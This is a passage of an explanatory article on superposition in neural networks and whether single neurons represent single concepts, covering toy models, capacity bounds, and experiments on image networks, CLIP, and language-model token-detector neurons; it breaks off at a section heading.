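W is a grid of weights whose ith column is the direction for feature i, and Wᵀ is the same grid turned on its side, so the network reads each feature with the direction it used to store it. The constants b can cancel small amounts of noise. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss, which adds up the squared errors, each weighted by the importance I of its feature:

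L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance stands for how much a feature helps with the task. A detector for floppy ears would be important in a network that classifies dog breeds.

A network with a single number h for storing two features, x₁ and x₂, could store the first and ignore the second, always outputting the second's average. Or it could store both in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, and read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This works perfectly when only one feature is present. When both are, they partly cancel. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3, and the network recovers 0.3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

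Let p be the probability that each feature is present, and suppose the two features are equally important. Ignoring the second feature gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4. Storing both gives p²/3, because errors occur only when both are present. At p = 0.9, ignoring the second feature is better, with a loss of 0.098 compared with 0.27 for storing both. At p = 0.1, storing both reduces the loss about ninefold, from 0.031 to 0.0033.

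Importance also matters, because sharing introduces errors in the first feature. Sharing is worthwhile only if the second feature is at least 6 percent as important as the first when p = 0.1, or at least 0.5 percent as important when p = 0.01.

The ReLU is essential because without it, a positive h would produce a negative reading for the second feature, which counts as an error. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, and in their experiments it always kept the m most important features. With the ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is present.

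In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, each pointing to a different corner of a pentagon.

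The changes between these arrangements were often abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues compare them to phase changes in physics. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly. He found that some of the changes are gradual, and that when both features are common and important, the best solution can store them in the *same* direction, so the network can't distinguish them.

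### From dedicated to shared neurons

Rotating all the directions in h together would leave the network's output unchanged. The individual numbers in h are therefore no different from other directions, and are not really neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to each number in h. This nonlinear step acts on each number separately, which distinguishes the axes from other directions. They call this a privileged basis, and it makes features more likely to line up with single neurons.

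They trained networks of this kind with five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance. For each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| Chance that a feature is present | Features represented | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20–50% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 15% | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 12% | 7 | 1 | 4 |
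| 5–8% | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 4% or less | 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the last row, each feature has its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. In the second row, the three most important features each have their own neuron, while the next three share two. A layer with more features than neurons can therefore contain both neurons that represent a single feature and neurons that represent several.

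Elhage and colleagues point out that this network doesn't benefit from the ReLU on its neurons and avoids using it where possible. They therefore set a task that requires a ReLU, in which 40 neurons must compute the absolute values of 100 features. The features could now be negative. If features didn't share neurons, each would need two, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features.

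When each feature was present at least 30 percent of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 3 percent, a few neurons were highly polysemantic and represented the least important features. At 0.1 percent, all 40 neurons were polysemantic. Between these two levels, the most important features tended to have their own neurons. Many neurons also had one main feature with a large weight and several minor ones with small weights. Such a neuron would look monosemantic if you checked only its strongest activations.

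All the features in these experiments were equally common and differed only in importance, so the experiments don't directly show whether common concepts get neurons first. In a more relevant experiment, Elhage and colleagues took the five features arranged in a pentagon and made one of them more common. The other four moved away from it. When that feature was made rarer, the other four moved closer, and below a certain frequency the network stopped representing it. So more common features had less interference, at least in this case.

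Because the experimenters chose the features, they could confirm that ordinary training can produce superposition, but the toy model doesn't show how much of it there is in a large network. In most of the experiments the features are independent of one another, while real concepts tend to occur together, as snouts and fur do. Real networks also have no known list of features to check against. Elhage and colleagues expect the mixture of dedicated and shared neurons to carry over to real networks, but are much less sure about pentagons and other geometric arrangements. Groups at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, and Redwood found that the boundaries between the regimes depend heavily on the activation function.

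Interference also makes a network easier to fool. In the toy model, an attacker can disturb an important feature by slightly changing many others that overlap with it. The damage from the worst small change to the input more than tripled as superposition developed.

### How many features fit?

The number of neurons a layer needs depends on what the next layer must do with the features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, consider a layer that stores m features as directions, with at most k present at a time. They require that a weighted sum of the neurons' activations can recover each feature to within a fixed error, whichever features are present. They prove that on the order of k² log m neurons are enough, and that nearly as many, on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k), are necessary.

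The number of neurons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from a million features to a billion takes only 1.5 times as many neurons. Doubling k, the number of features present at the same time, takes four times as many.

The k² comes from the worst case, in which all k contributions have the same sign. To keep the total error below ε in that case, the interference between any two features has to be below ε/k. Random directions have interference of about 1/√n, so n has to grow with k².

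Nearly this many neurons are needed, because with too few, the reading for some feature must overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k others. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. If an input contains exactly k features whose overlaps share that sign, the reading is off by more than ε.

Adding a constant and a ReLU to the readout makes little difference. Neither can reverse the order of two readings, so if an input without a dog gives a higher reading than an input with a dog, no threshold will correctly separate them.

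A more powerful readout can recover the features from fewer neurons. A classic method from compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, searches for the features with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed activations. It needs only about k log(m/k) neurons to recover k active features out of m possible ones, but a single layer can't carry out this search.

*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that on the order of k log m neurons are enough if a weighted sum only has to work with high probability for a given set of features, rather than in the worst case. This is because interference from random directions mostly cancels and grows with √k instead of k.

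The formulas in these proofs also give actual numbers. The table applies them to a million features, allowing errors of up to 0.5.

| Requirement | Neurons, 10 features present | Neurons, 20 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Enough on-off patterns for every set | 178 | 338 |
| Weighted sums work with 99 percent probability (Vompa) | about 1,500 | about 3,100 |
| Weighted sums work for every set (Garg and colleagues) | about 22,000 | about 88,000 |

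The first row is a minimum for on-off neurons, and the other two give numbers that are certain to be enough. The second row fits the earlier example, in which 1,600 neurons handled 10 concepts almost without error but made mistakes with 20.

Vompa's result assumes that directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together, which probably isn't true of real directions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. That usually helps, because each reinforces the other, but it could cause errors with "Christmas in July". Vompa also notes that a transformer could in principle use several layers to run a search like the one in compressed sensing, which would let it store more features than any single weighted sum can read.

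Both theorems allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but only while k stays fixed. If each of a million features appears in one of every 50,000 inputs, an average input contains 20 of them. Adding another million equally common features raises that to 40. In the toy model, where all features are equally common, doubling the hidden dimensions only doubled the number of features the network learned.

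This is less of a problem because real concepts are not equally common. If they follow Zipf's law, going from one million concepts to two million raises the average number present by only about 5 percent, because the new concepts are rare. Networks could then have a very large number of concepts in superposition, most of which rarely come up.

### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to combine its features, such as working out that a dog and a barking sound make a barking dog. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer can't simply read out every stored feature, because it has only one weighted sum per neuron. It has to compute new features that share neurons too.

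*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can work for a simple task. Given m features that are each present or absent, the network must detect every pair that is present together. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair. Each neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so it fires only when both features are present. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

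Their alternative connects each neuron to a random group of features, so that it fires when at least two features in the group are present. A neuron connected to "dog", "barking", "bridge" and "violin" fires for a barking dog and for a violin on a bridge. To detect a barking dog, the next layer averages all the neurons connected to both "dog" and "barking". These neurons also fire for other pairs, but those pairs differ from neuron to neuron, so they have little effect on the average.

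For large m, this takes fewer neurons than there are features, and far fewer than there are pairs. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights can support the same kind of readout, so training would not have to build it from scratch.

In the simplest version of the proof, the number of neurons grows with the eighth power of log m. For 1,000 features, that power is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs, before counting any constants. This version therefore guarantees a saving only with many more features.

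A network can compute far fewer features than it can store. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. They derive this limit by counting possible tasks instead of directions. A network's parameters determine which task it performs, so they need enough bits to distinguish all of those tasks.

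To rearrange a million features into a given order, a network's weights must encode one of 1,000,000! possible orders, which takes about 18.5 million bits. A 1,600 × 1,600 grid of weights has 2.56 million parameters, which hold 20.5 million bits at eight bits each, barely enough. Rearranging ten million features takes 218 million bits, more than ten times what the grid can hold. By contrast, storing ten million features instead of one million takes only about 17 percent more neurons.

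So the number of features a network can compute depends on how many parameters it has rather than how many neurons. This resembles Collins and Jin's point that the brain stores what it knows in its connections. It also matters for the counting argument, because a large network has thousands of parameters per neuron.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit, using on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons to compute m′ features. It deals with features that are either present or absent, and its size grows exponentially with the number present at once. The limit assumes that each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and that the outputs must come in a set order, and it is weaker if the order doesn't matter. Recognising objects in photographs is not obviously a task of this kind, so the theorem is only a rough guide to a real network's capacity.

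### What sharing does to the counting argument

According to the counting argument, most things in images can't each have their own neuron. Superposition explains how a network can represent them anyway. A layer of 1,600 neurons can store a million concepts, as long as few of them are present at once.

A layer that represents more concepts than it has neurons could still have a neuron for "dog". If a layer of 1,600 neurons represents a million concepts in random directions, every neuron has a small weight in every concept, and none stands for anything in particular. But the same layer could instead give one neuron to each of the 800 most common concepts and let the other 999,200 concepts share the remaining 800 neurons.

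Under Zipf's law, the 800 most common of a million concepts account for about half of all use. If each of these has its own neuron and 20 concepts are present, about 10 of them will have their own neurons and the other 10 will share the remaining 800. The noise for the shared concepts has a standard deviation of √(10/800), or about 0.11, the same as when all 20 concepts shared all 1,600 neurons. Giving the common concepts their own neurons therefore removes their interference without increasing the average noise for the rare ones. A concept as common as "dog" could well be one of the 800.

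Training may not produce this arrangement, even where it would work. In the toy networks, the neurons ended up all dedicated to single features, all shared among several, or a mixture of the two, depending on how common and important the features were.

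## What have experiments on image networks found?

Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Stanford and Google ran something close to a direct test of the counting argument in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012). They trained a network with a billion parameters on unlabelled pictures and then searched it for a neuron that detects faces.

### A face neuron in a billion-parameter network

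Le and colleagues took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained the network to reconstruct the frames from its own activations. The training took three days on 1,000 computers, and nothing in it indicated which frames contained faces.

They then collected 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random objects from ImageNet. For each neuron they tried 20 thresholds, counted an image as a face if the neuron's activation was above the threshold, and kept the best accuracy. They did the same for cat faces and human bodies, with the same proportion of positive images.

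| Percentage of test images classified correctly | Faces | Cat faces | Human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Best linear filter | 74.0 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| Best neuron in the trained network | 81.7 | 74.6 | 76.8 |

A linear filter here is a patch cut from a training image and compared directly with each test image. The row gives the best of 100,000 such patches. (For cats and bodies, the text of the paper gives figures that differ from these by up to 0.6 points.)

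Le and colleagues chose each concept first, then picked the best neuron and threshold for it using the same images on which they reported its accuracy. Some neuron has to come out best for any concept, even in an untrained network. The untrained network's best face neuron, picked in the same way, was 2.2 points more accurate than always answering "no", while the trained network's was 16.9 points more accurate. Most of the trained neuron's gain over always answering "no" therefore came from training rather than from selecting the best neuron and threshold.

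The neuron's ability to detect faces depended on seeing faces during training. When Le and colleagues trained the network without any images in which a face-detection program had found a face, the best neuron reached only 72.5 percent accuracy, slightly worse than the best linear filter. In tests with sets of ten faces, the original neuron kept responding when the researchers shifted, resized or turned the faces, so it was not just matching one arrangement of pixels.

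Still, the face neuron is some way from being specific to faces. It made about half as many errors as always answering "no" would, and the cat and body neurons made only 28 and 34 percent fewer. More than a third of the test images were faces, which also makes the neuron look more specific than it would on ordinary images. If it were right 81.7 percent of the time on both faces and other images, and 3 percent of ordinary images showed a face, only about 12 percent of the ordinary images that made it fire would contain one.

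If the counting argument is right, a search for a randomly chosen concept will usually fail. Le and colleagues had some success with all three concepts they searched for, but they did not choose them at random. They looked for cats and bodies because both are common on YouTube. Their success fits the idea that common concepts are the first to get neurons, but it doesn't show whether less common concepts get them too.

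### Single neurons and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued that single neurons represent concepts no better than almost any other direction in the same layer, which would make a face neuron less remarkable. They listed the images that most strongly activated a given neuron. For comparison, they gave every neuron in the layer a random weight and listed the images with the highest weighted sums.

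Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions, which are random combinations of a layer's neurons. They used a network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a neuron. For example, one neuron's top digits shared a round lower stroke, and one random direction's top digits shared a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaning is in the layer's whole space of activations rather than in its individual neurons.

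"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compares single neurons with random directions using a few rows of pictures, judged by eye. Similar images produce similar activations, so the images that activate any direction most strongly will probably look alike, whether or not the direction stands for anything. The paper does not make this comparison on its billion-parameter network, which it uses only to show that tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier miss a car.

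Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored neurons instead of judging them by eye. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts of objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels marked individual pixels. For each neuron, they marked the places in the images where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They then divided the area where these places overlapped a concept by the total area that either covered, a ratio called intersection over union. They counted a neuron as a detector for the concept with the highest ratio if that ratio was above 0.04.

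That threshold is low. If the neuron's area and the concept's area are the same size, only 8 percent of each has to overlap. Chance would give about 0.5 percent, so a neuron that counts as a detector clearly favours its concept, but it may also fire on many other things.

To test the claim about random directions, Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet they had trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts. The rotation replaced the layer's 256 neurons with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. This loses no information, since the next layer could undo the rotation and produce the same output. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, though it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as neurons.

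A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), describes ten repeats of the rotation on networks trained on scenes and on objects. The number of detectors fell in both. The researchers also retrained the upper layers of a network on rotated activations, and the network's accuracy improved by about as much as it did without the rotation. The neurons of these networks therefore do match concepts better than random directions do, even though the networks could perform just as well without the match. (Why training favours the neurons' axes is a separate question.)

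Bau and colleagues also tested whether more neurons would lead to more detectors. They widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 neurons to 768 and simplified the layers above it. The new network was about as accurate as the old one and had detectors for many more concepts. But widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 neurons, did not significantly increase the number of concepts detected.

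If concepts lacked their own neurons only because there were too few neurons, the number of concepts with their own neuron should have kept rising. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that recognising scenes may not require more. The labels could also be responsible, because a neuron for something outside the list of 1,197 concepts would not count.

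### How many neurons does a concept need?

A year later, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used the counting argument in *Net2Vec* to infer that a network must represent at least some concepts with combinations of neurons. They then measured how much a combination adds over a single neuron.

*Net2Vec* used the labelled images from *Network Dissection* to compare the single neuron that best marked out each of 682 concepts with a trained, weighted combination of all the neurons in the same layer. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best neuron for 76 percent of the concepts. In the first layer, it did so for 92 percent. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects.

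Combinations of neurons can be expected to usually score higher than the best single neuron, because a single neuron is a combination in which all the other weights are zero, so the size of the gap matters more. Combinations scored roughly two to four times as high as the best neuron in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as high in networks trained without them.

Fong and Vedaldi also varied how many neurons they combined. Accuracy at marking out objects stopped improving at about 16 of the layer's 256 neurons. Parts and materials needed about 8, and colours 128. When the task was only to decide whether a concept appeared in the image, most kinds of concept needed about 50. Representing a concept in this layer therefore takes more than one neuron but far fewer than all of them.

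They tested the best "dog" neuron in that layer. It scored zero on many photographs of dogs, often because its activation never passed the threshold. The weighted combination usually gave a recognisable outline of the dog, even on photographs where it did relatively badly. Pictures of a neuron's strongest responses don't show this kind of failure because they leave out the dogs that the neuron misses.

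Fong and Vedaldi tested whether concepts share neurons by counting how many concepts each neuron was best for. Many neurons were best for several, and many others for none. Some sharing was inevitable, because with 682 concepts and 256 neurons, each neuron has to be best for 2.7 concepts on average, even if every neuron responds to only one thing. Some of the shared concepts are also closely related. For example, neuron 66 fires on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which could be counted as three concepts or one.

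These experiments measure how well a neuron's activity tracks a concept, not how the neuron affects the network's output. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes experiments from Bau's doctoral research that tested this effect by switching neurons off. In a network that classifies scenes, switching off one neuron that responds to snow lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent. The neuron helps the network recognise ski resorts, but the network can still recognise most of them without it.

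The same research included experiments on a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off 20 neurons associated with trees removed more than half of the tree pixels from its pictures, so even these 20 neurons did not account for all the trees. Turning on the neurons for doors added doors in sensible places but had no effect in the sky, which suggests that other neurons also help determine whether a door appears.

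### Neurons that respond to both pictures and words

Some neurons in CLIP, a network that matches images with text, respond to much more abstract things. OpenAI reported in 2021 that one neuron fires for a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. Other neurons respond to famous people, facial expressions, regions of the world or styles of art.

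OpenAI compared the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP to the human brain cell that responds to Halle Berry's face and name. Feucht, writing with Bau, has doubts about the comparison. CLIP learns by matching pictures to captions, so it has to connect a picture of a spider with the word "spider". The brain recordings are also disputed, and one of the scientists behind them now has doubts about this line of research.

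The Spider-Man neuron fires on the written word "spider", on photographs of spiders and on a man in a Spider-Man costume, so it does not quite stand for either the word or the animal. People easily recognise the association between the three inputs. OpenAI called such neurons extreme examples of "multi-faceted" neurons, which respond to several distinct cases.

In older networks, the things that activate a single neuron often have no obvious connection. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes neurons in the upper layers of an image classifier. When a computer generated images to activate some of these neurons, the results often showed the same odd mixture regardless of the starting point, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub. Other neurons in the same layers consistently produced images of one thing, such as an arch or a bird that looked like a quail.

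At least one CLIP neuron clearly affects how the model classifies images. It responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and OpenAI could get CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making the neuron fire. This is a weakness in CLIP, but also good evidence that later steps use the neuron to recognise things connected with money.

OpenAI looked at the images that most strongly activated each neuron in one version of CLIP and found most of the neurons easy to interpret. Unlike Le's search, this one started with a neuron and then looked for a concept. The result is therefore compatible with the researchers' failure to find a neuron for San Francisco when they started with that concept.

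### Do larger networks have clearer neurons?

A larger network has more neurons, so each one might represent fewer concepts. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether neurons in larger networks are easier to understand. They sampled 767 units from nine networks and recorded more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Of those responses, 76,000 passed all their quality checks.

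Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then saw two new images and had to choose the one that activated the unit more strongly. A random guess would be right half the time. In the easiest trials, the new images came from the two extremes of the unit's activations, and people were right about 80 percent of the time. If people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 60 percent of these trials.

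None of the nine networks did better than the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and two newer designs did slightly worse. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no practical difference.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the trials harder for two of the networks. They replaced the strongest image with one from around the 99th percentile, which still activated the unit more than about 99 percent of images did. Accuracy dropped sharply, and dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. When people saw only computer-generated examples, accuracy at the 99th percentile was already close to chance.

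The harder trials would underrate a perfect detector of something rare. A neuron that fired only for one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories would respond to about 0.1 percent of the images, so an image from the 99th percentile would not show that category. A neuron that detects dogs should do better, because about 12 percent of the categories are dog breeds. But a perfect detector would have a separate group of high activations, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations tapered off smoothly. The units they tested seem to respond to many images to varying degrees rather than only to one thing.

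The study's largest network had 89 million parameters, 13 times as many as the smallest but less than a tenth as many as the network in which Le's team found the face neuron. The study is therefore good evidence that a moderate increase in size doesn't make the average unit easier to interpret, but weak evidence about networks with billions of parameters.

People may also find a direction easier to understand than a neuron. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Local vs Distributed Representations*, 2024) compared the two in ResNet-50, one of the networks from the earlier study. For each of 80 neurons, they took the 300 images that activated it most and split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest and gave people a similar choice between two images.

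| Experiment | Correct for neurons | Correct for directions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Weakly activating examples drawn from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Computer-generated examples added | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Directions had a larger advantage over neurons in deeper layers. They also mattered more to the network's decisions. Removing a direction usually lowered the network's score for an image's category more than removing a neuron did, except in the earliest group of layers.

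The comparison favours directions somewhat, because Colin and colleagues could pick the most common of ten patterns for each direction but had no such choice for neurons. They also say that the test measures how alike a set of images looks, not whether people understand what the unit represents.

The second experiment addressed a shortcut. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys, a participant can reject a new image of a monkey without knowing what the unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, later measured the effect of such shortcuts. It replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates a unit. Participants should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32,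 a vision transformer.

This correction reverses the ranking of those two networks. ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and the transformer 80 percent, but the transformer beat its own baseline by about 27 points and ResNet-50 by about 23. Small differences between networks in the 2023 study may therefore reflect the test as much as the neurons. The correction also makes the 80 percent figure less impressive, because some correct answers didn't require knowing what the unit detects.

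### Large vision transformers and image generators

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), the largest test of scale so far, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues asked whether different networks develop the same neurons. They studied vision transformers and image generators with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The largest was more than 50 times the size of any network in the 2023 study.

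Dravid and colleagues had a generator produce 50,000 images, ran these through a second network that analyses images, and compared the activity of every neuron in one network with that of every neuron in the other. They called two neurons "Rosetta neurons" if each was the other's closest match. Networks with random weights had very few of them, so comparing a large number of neurons does not by itself explain the matches.

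Larger networks had more Rosetta neurons, but the number grew only as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The networks ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, this 15-fold increase in size gives about five times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls by two thirds.

To judge whether neurons were monosemantic, Dravid and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. In larger networks, the proportion of neurons that passed this test was higher among Rosetta neurons but lower among the others. This held in two families of vision transformers and in the generators.

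This may explain why the 2023 study found no effect of size. If some neurons become clearer while most become less clear, the average over randomly chosen neurons could stay about the same.

Dravid and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. In their model, a network represents more features than it has neurons, and the importance of the rth most important feature is proportional to 1/r^β, with β greater than 1. The network has a limited capacity for separating features, proportional to its number of neurons N. Making a feature clearer in a single neuron always helps, but with diminishing returns. The best use of this capacity is to separate the most important features and leave the rest mixed together.

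In this model, the number of features with a clear neuron of their own grows as N^(1/β). If β is 2, four times as many neurons give twice as many clear features, and the features that were already clear become clearer. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The model fits the measurements, but it assumes that training results in the best use of the budget. Dravid and colleagues have not derived this assumption from how training works.

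Size alone does not determine how many Rosetta neurons a network has. In one family of networks, DINOv3, the number did not grow steadily with size, although its predecessor, DINOv2, followed the usual pattern. DINOv3's training adds a constraint on the activations in the middle of the network, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged among neurons.

Training methods can also change a network's organisation without making its neurons clearer. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained vision transformers with an added penalty that favours placing related neurons near one another. Clusters of neighbouring neurons became 2.79 times as effective at producing the network's behaviour as random sets of the same size, but individual neurons scored no higher on standard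 measures of monosemanticity.

More capable networks don't seem to be easier to understand either. In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues asked people to click where a feature would appear in a new image. The features were learned directions rather than single neurons, because neurons are so often polysemantic. On a scale where 50 is chance, people scored 86 on the features of a transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and between 71 and 80 on those of four newer general-purpose networks of similar size. Across six networks, people's scores had no significant correlation with how well the networks performed on other tasks, though six is a small sample.

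Very large image networks probably have a smaller share of clear neurons than small ones. They seem to have more clear neurons in total, though, so a researcher looking for a neuron for a common visual concept may have better luck in a large network. The evidence for both findings comes mainly from the 20 images that activate each neuron most strongly. When Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 more images per neuron, it classified fewer neurons as monosemantic, and even 50 images can't show whether a neuron stays inactive when its concept is absent.

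## Do language models have neurons for single words?

A common word is a good candidate for a concept with its own neuron, because a language model receives the word directly, whereas an image network has to detect a dog from thousands of pixels. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, each with a numbered place in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word such as "dog" is usually one token, though "Dog" and "dogs" may be separate tokens. Rarer words are split into several tokens.

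A language model also predicts tokens. At each position, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The score for "dog" is, in a sense, a unit for that word, and every language model has one, but it appears only at the last step. Nothing assigns tokens to the neurons in the MLP layers, so whether any of them stands for a word depends on training.

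A neuron could stand for a word in two ways. It could detect "dog" by firing when the current token is "dog", or promote "dog" by making it more likely as the next token. A neuron that promotes "dog" might fire on "the" in "she went out to walk the", so the text that activates it need not contain "dog". Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, call the study of what activates a neuron "input-centred" and the study of how the neuron affects the output "output-centred". Input-centred study is probably more common.

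### Enough neurons for every token

The counting argument is weaker for words than for visible things, because a vocabulary has a known and fairly modest size.

| Model | Tokens in the vocabulary | Neurons per block | Neurons in all | Neurons per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 50,257 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 6,400 | 307,200 | 6 |
| OPT-66B | about 50,000 | 36,864 | 2,359,296 | 47 |
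| Llama 3.1 8B | about 128,000 | 14,336 | 458,752 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 128,000 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 | 52 |

GPT-2 Small has fewer neurons than tokens in its vocabulary, so at least 13,393 tokens can't have their own neuron. The other models have enough neurons for several per token, but no single layer in any of the models has enough for one per token. Even in Llama 3.1 405B, one layer's neurons could cover only about 40 percent of the vocabulary, so the neurons for different tokens would have to be spread across layers.

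GPT-2 XL has far too few neurons to give one to every possible pair of tokens. Its vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, more than 8,000 for each neuron. Most of these pairs never occur in real text, but a model that gave each common phrase a neuron could still run out of neurons.

### Neurons that detect a token

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for token detectors in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to fire at least 95 percent of the time on each of at most five tokens, and those tokens had to account for at least 95 percent of its firing.

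In the largest model, 5,351 neurons passed. Most of them respond to several forms of one word, which differ in capitalization, ending or whether a space comes first, so these neurons are closer to neurons for words than for tokens. Together they cover more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary. The layers divide up these tokens. No layer covers more than about 1,500, and most of the tokens a layer detects have no detector in any earlier layer.

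So some words do have their own neurons. But the detectors make up only 0.2 percent of the model's neurons, and about four fifths of the vocabulary has no detector. (These counts are approximate. The test used a little over 5 million tokens of text, in which many of the rarer tokens would appear only a few times.)

A shortage of neurons doesn't explain why the other tokens lack detectors. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the neurons never fired across more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, computer code, mathematics and court documents. Voita and colleagues call these neurons dead. Some of them may respond to patterns too rare to appear in this sample, but that would still leave a great many unused. The dead neurons are all in the first half of the network, which is also where the researchers looked for detectors.

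Larger models have more token detectors and more dead neurons, and the neurons that do fire respond to fewer different tokens. The exception is the model with 350 million parameters, which has no dead neurons and whose neurons respond to a wide range of tokens. Unlike the rest of the family, it normalizes the numbers after each attention and MLP step rather than before. This seemingly minor design choice can apparently affect whether a model has dead neurons and neurons that respond to only a few tokens.

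Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers process a limited number of simple patterns, such as words, and have enough neurons for some of these patterns to get one each, while later layers process meanings, which are far too numerous for that. This explanation applies the counting argument to each layer separately. It fits the pattern across layers and model sizes, but the comparison of models doesn't rule out causes other than the number of concepts.

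The detectors' effect on the output partly explains why a model detects a token it has just received. Through the network, the list of numbers at each position changes from a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one. More than 80 percent of the detectors push that list away from the tokens that triggered them. Many also promote likely next tokens, so a single neuron can detect one word and promote others.

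Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about words in an earlier study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), they adjusted an artificial input step by step until it activated one unit as strongly as possible. The input could be any weighted mixture of BERT's 30,522 tokens. Across 924 units, the best mixture activated a unit about 33 times as strongly as the best real word did.

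These mixtures hardly resembled words. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, while "sofa" scores 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues then took the 250 neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimized one input for all of them together. For 67 of the words, the result was closer to the original word than to any other. With only 10 neurons, this almost never happened. They concluded that single neurons don't encode words but that groups of 250 to 450 might.

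That conclusion probably doesn't carry over to the neurons in the OPT study. The BERT units are the outputs of an MLP layer after it has compressed its result, not the neurons inside it. No nonlinear function has acted on each output separately, so features are less likely to line up with them. The artificial inputs are also a problem, because a neuron that fires only for "dog" in ordinary text could respond even more strongly to a mixture that no text contains.

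### Neurons that promote a token

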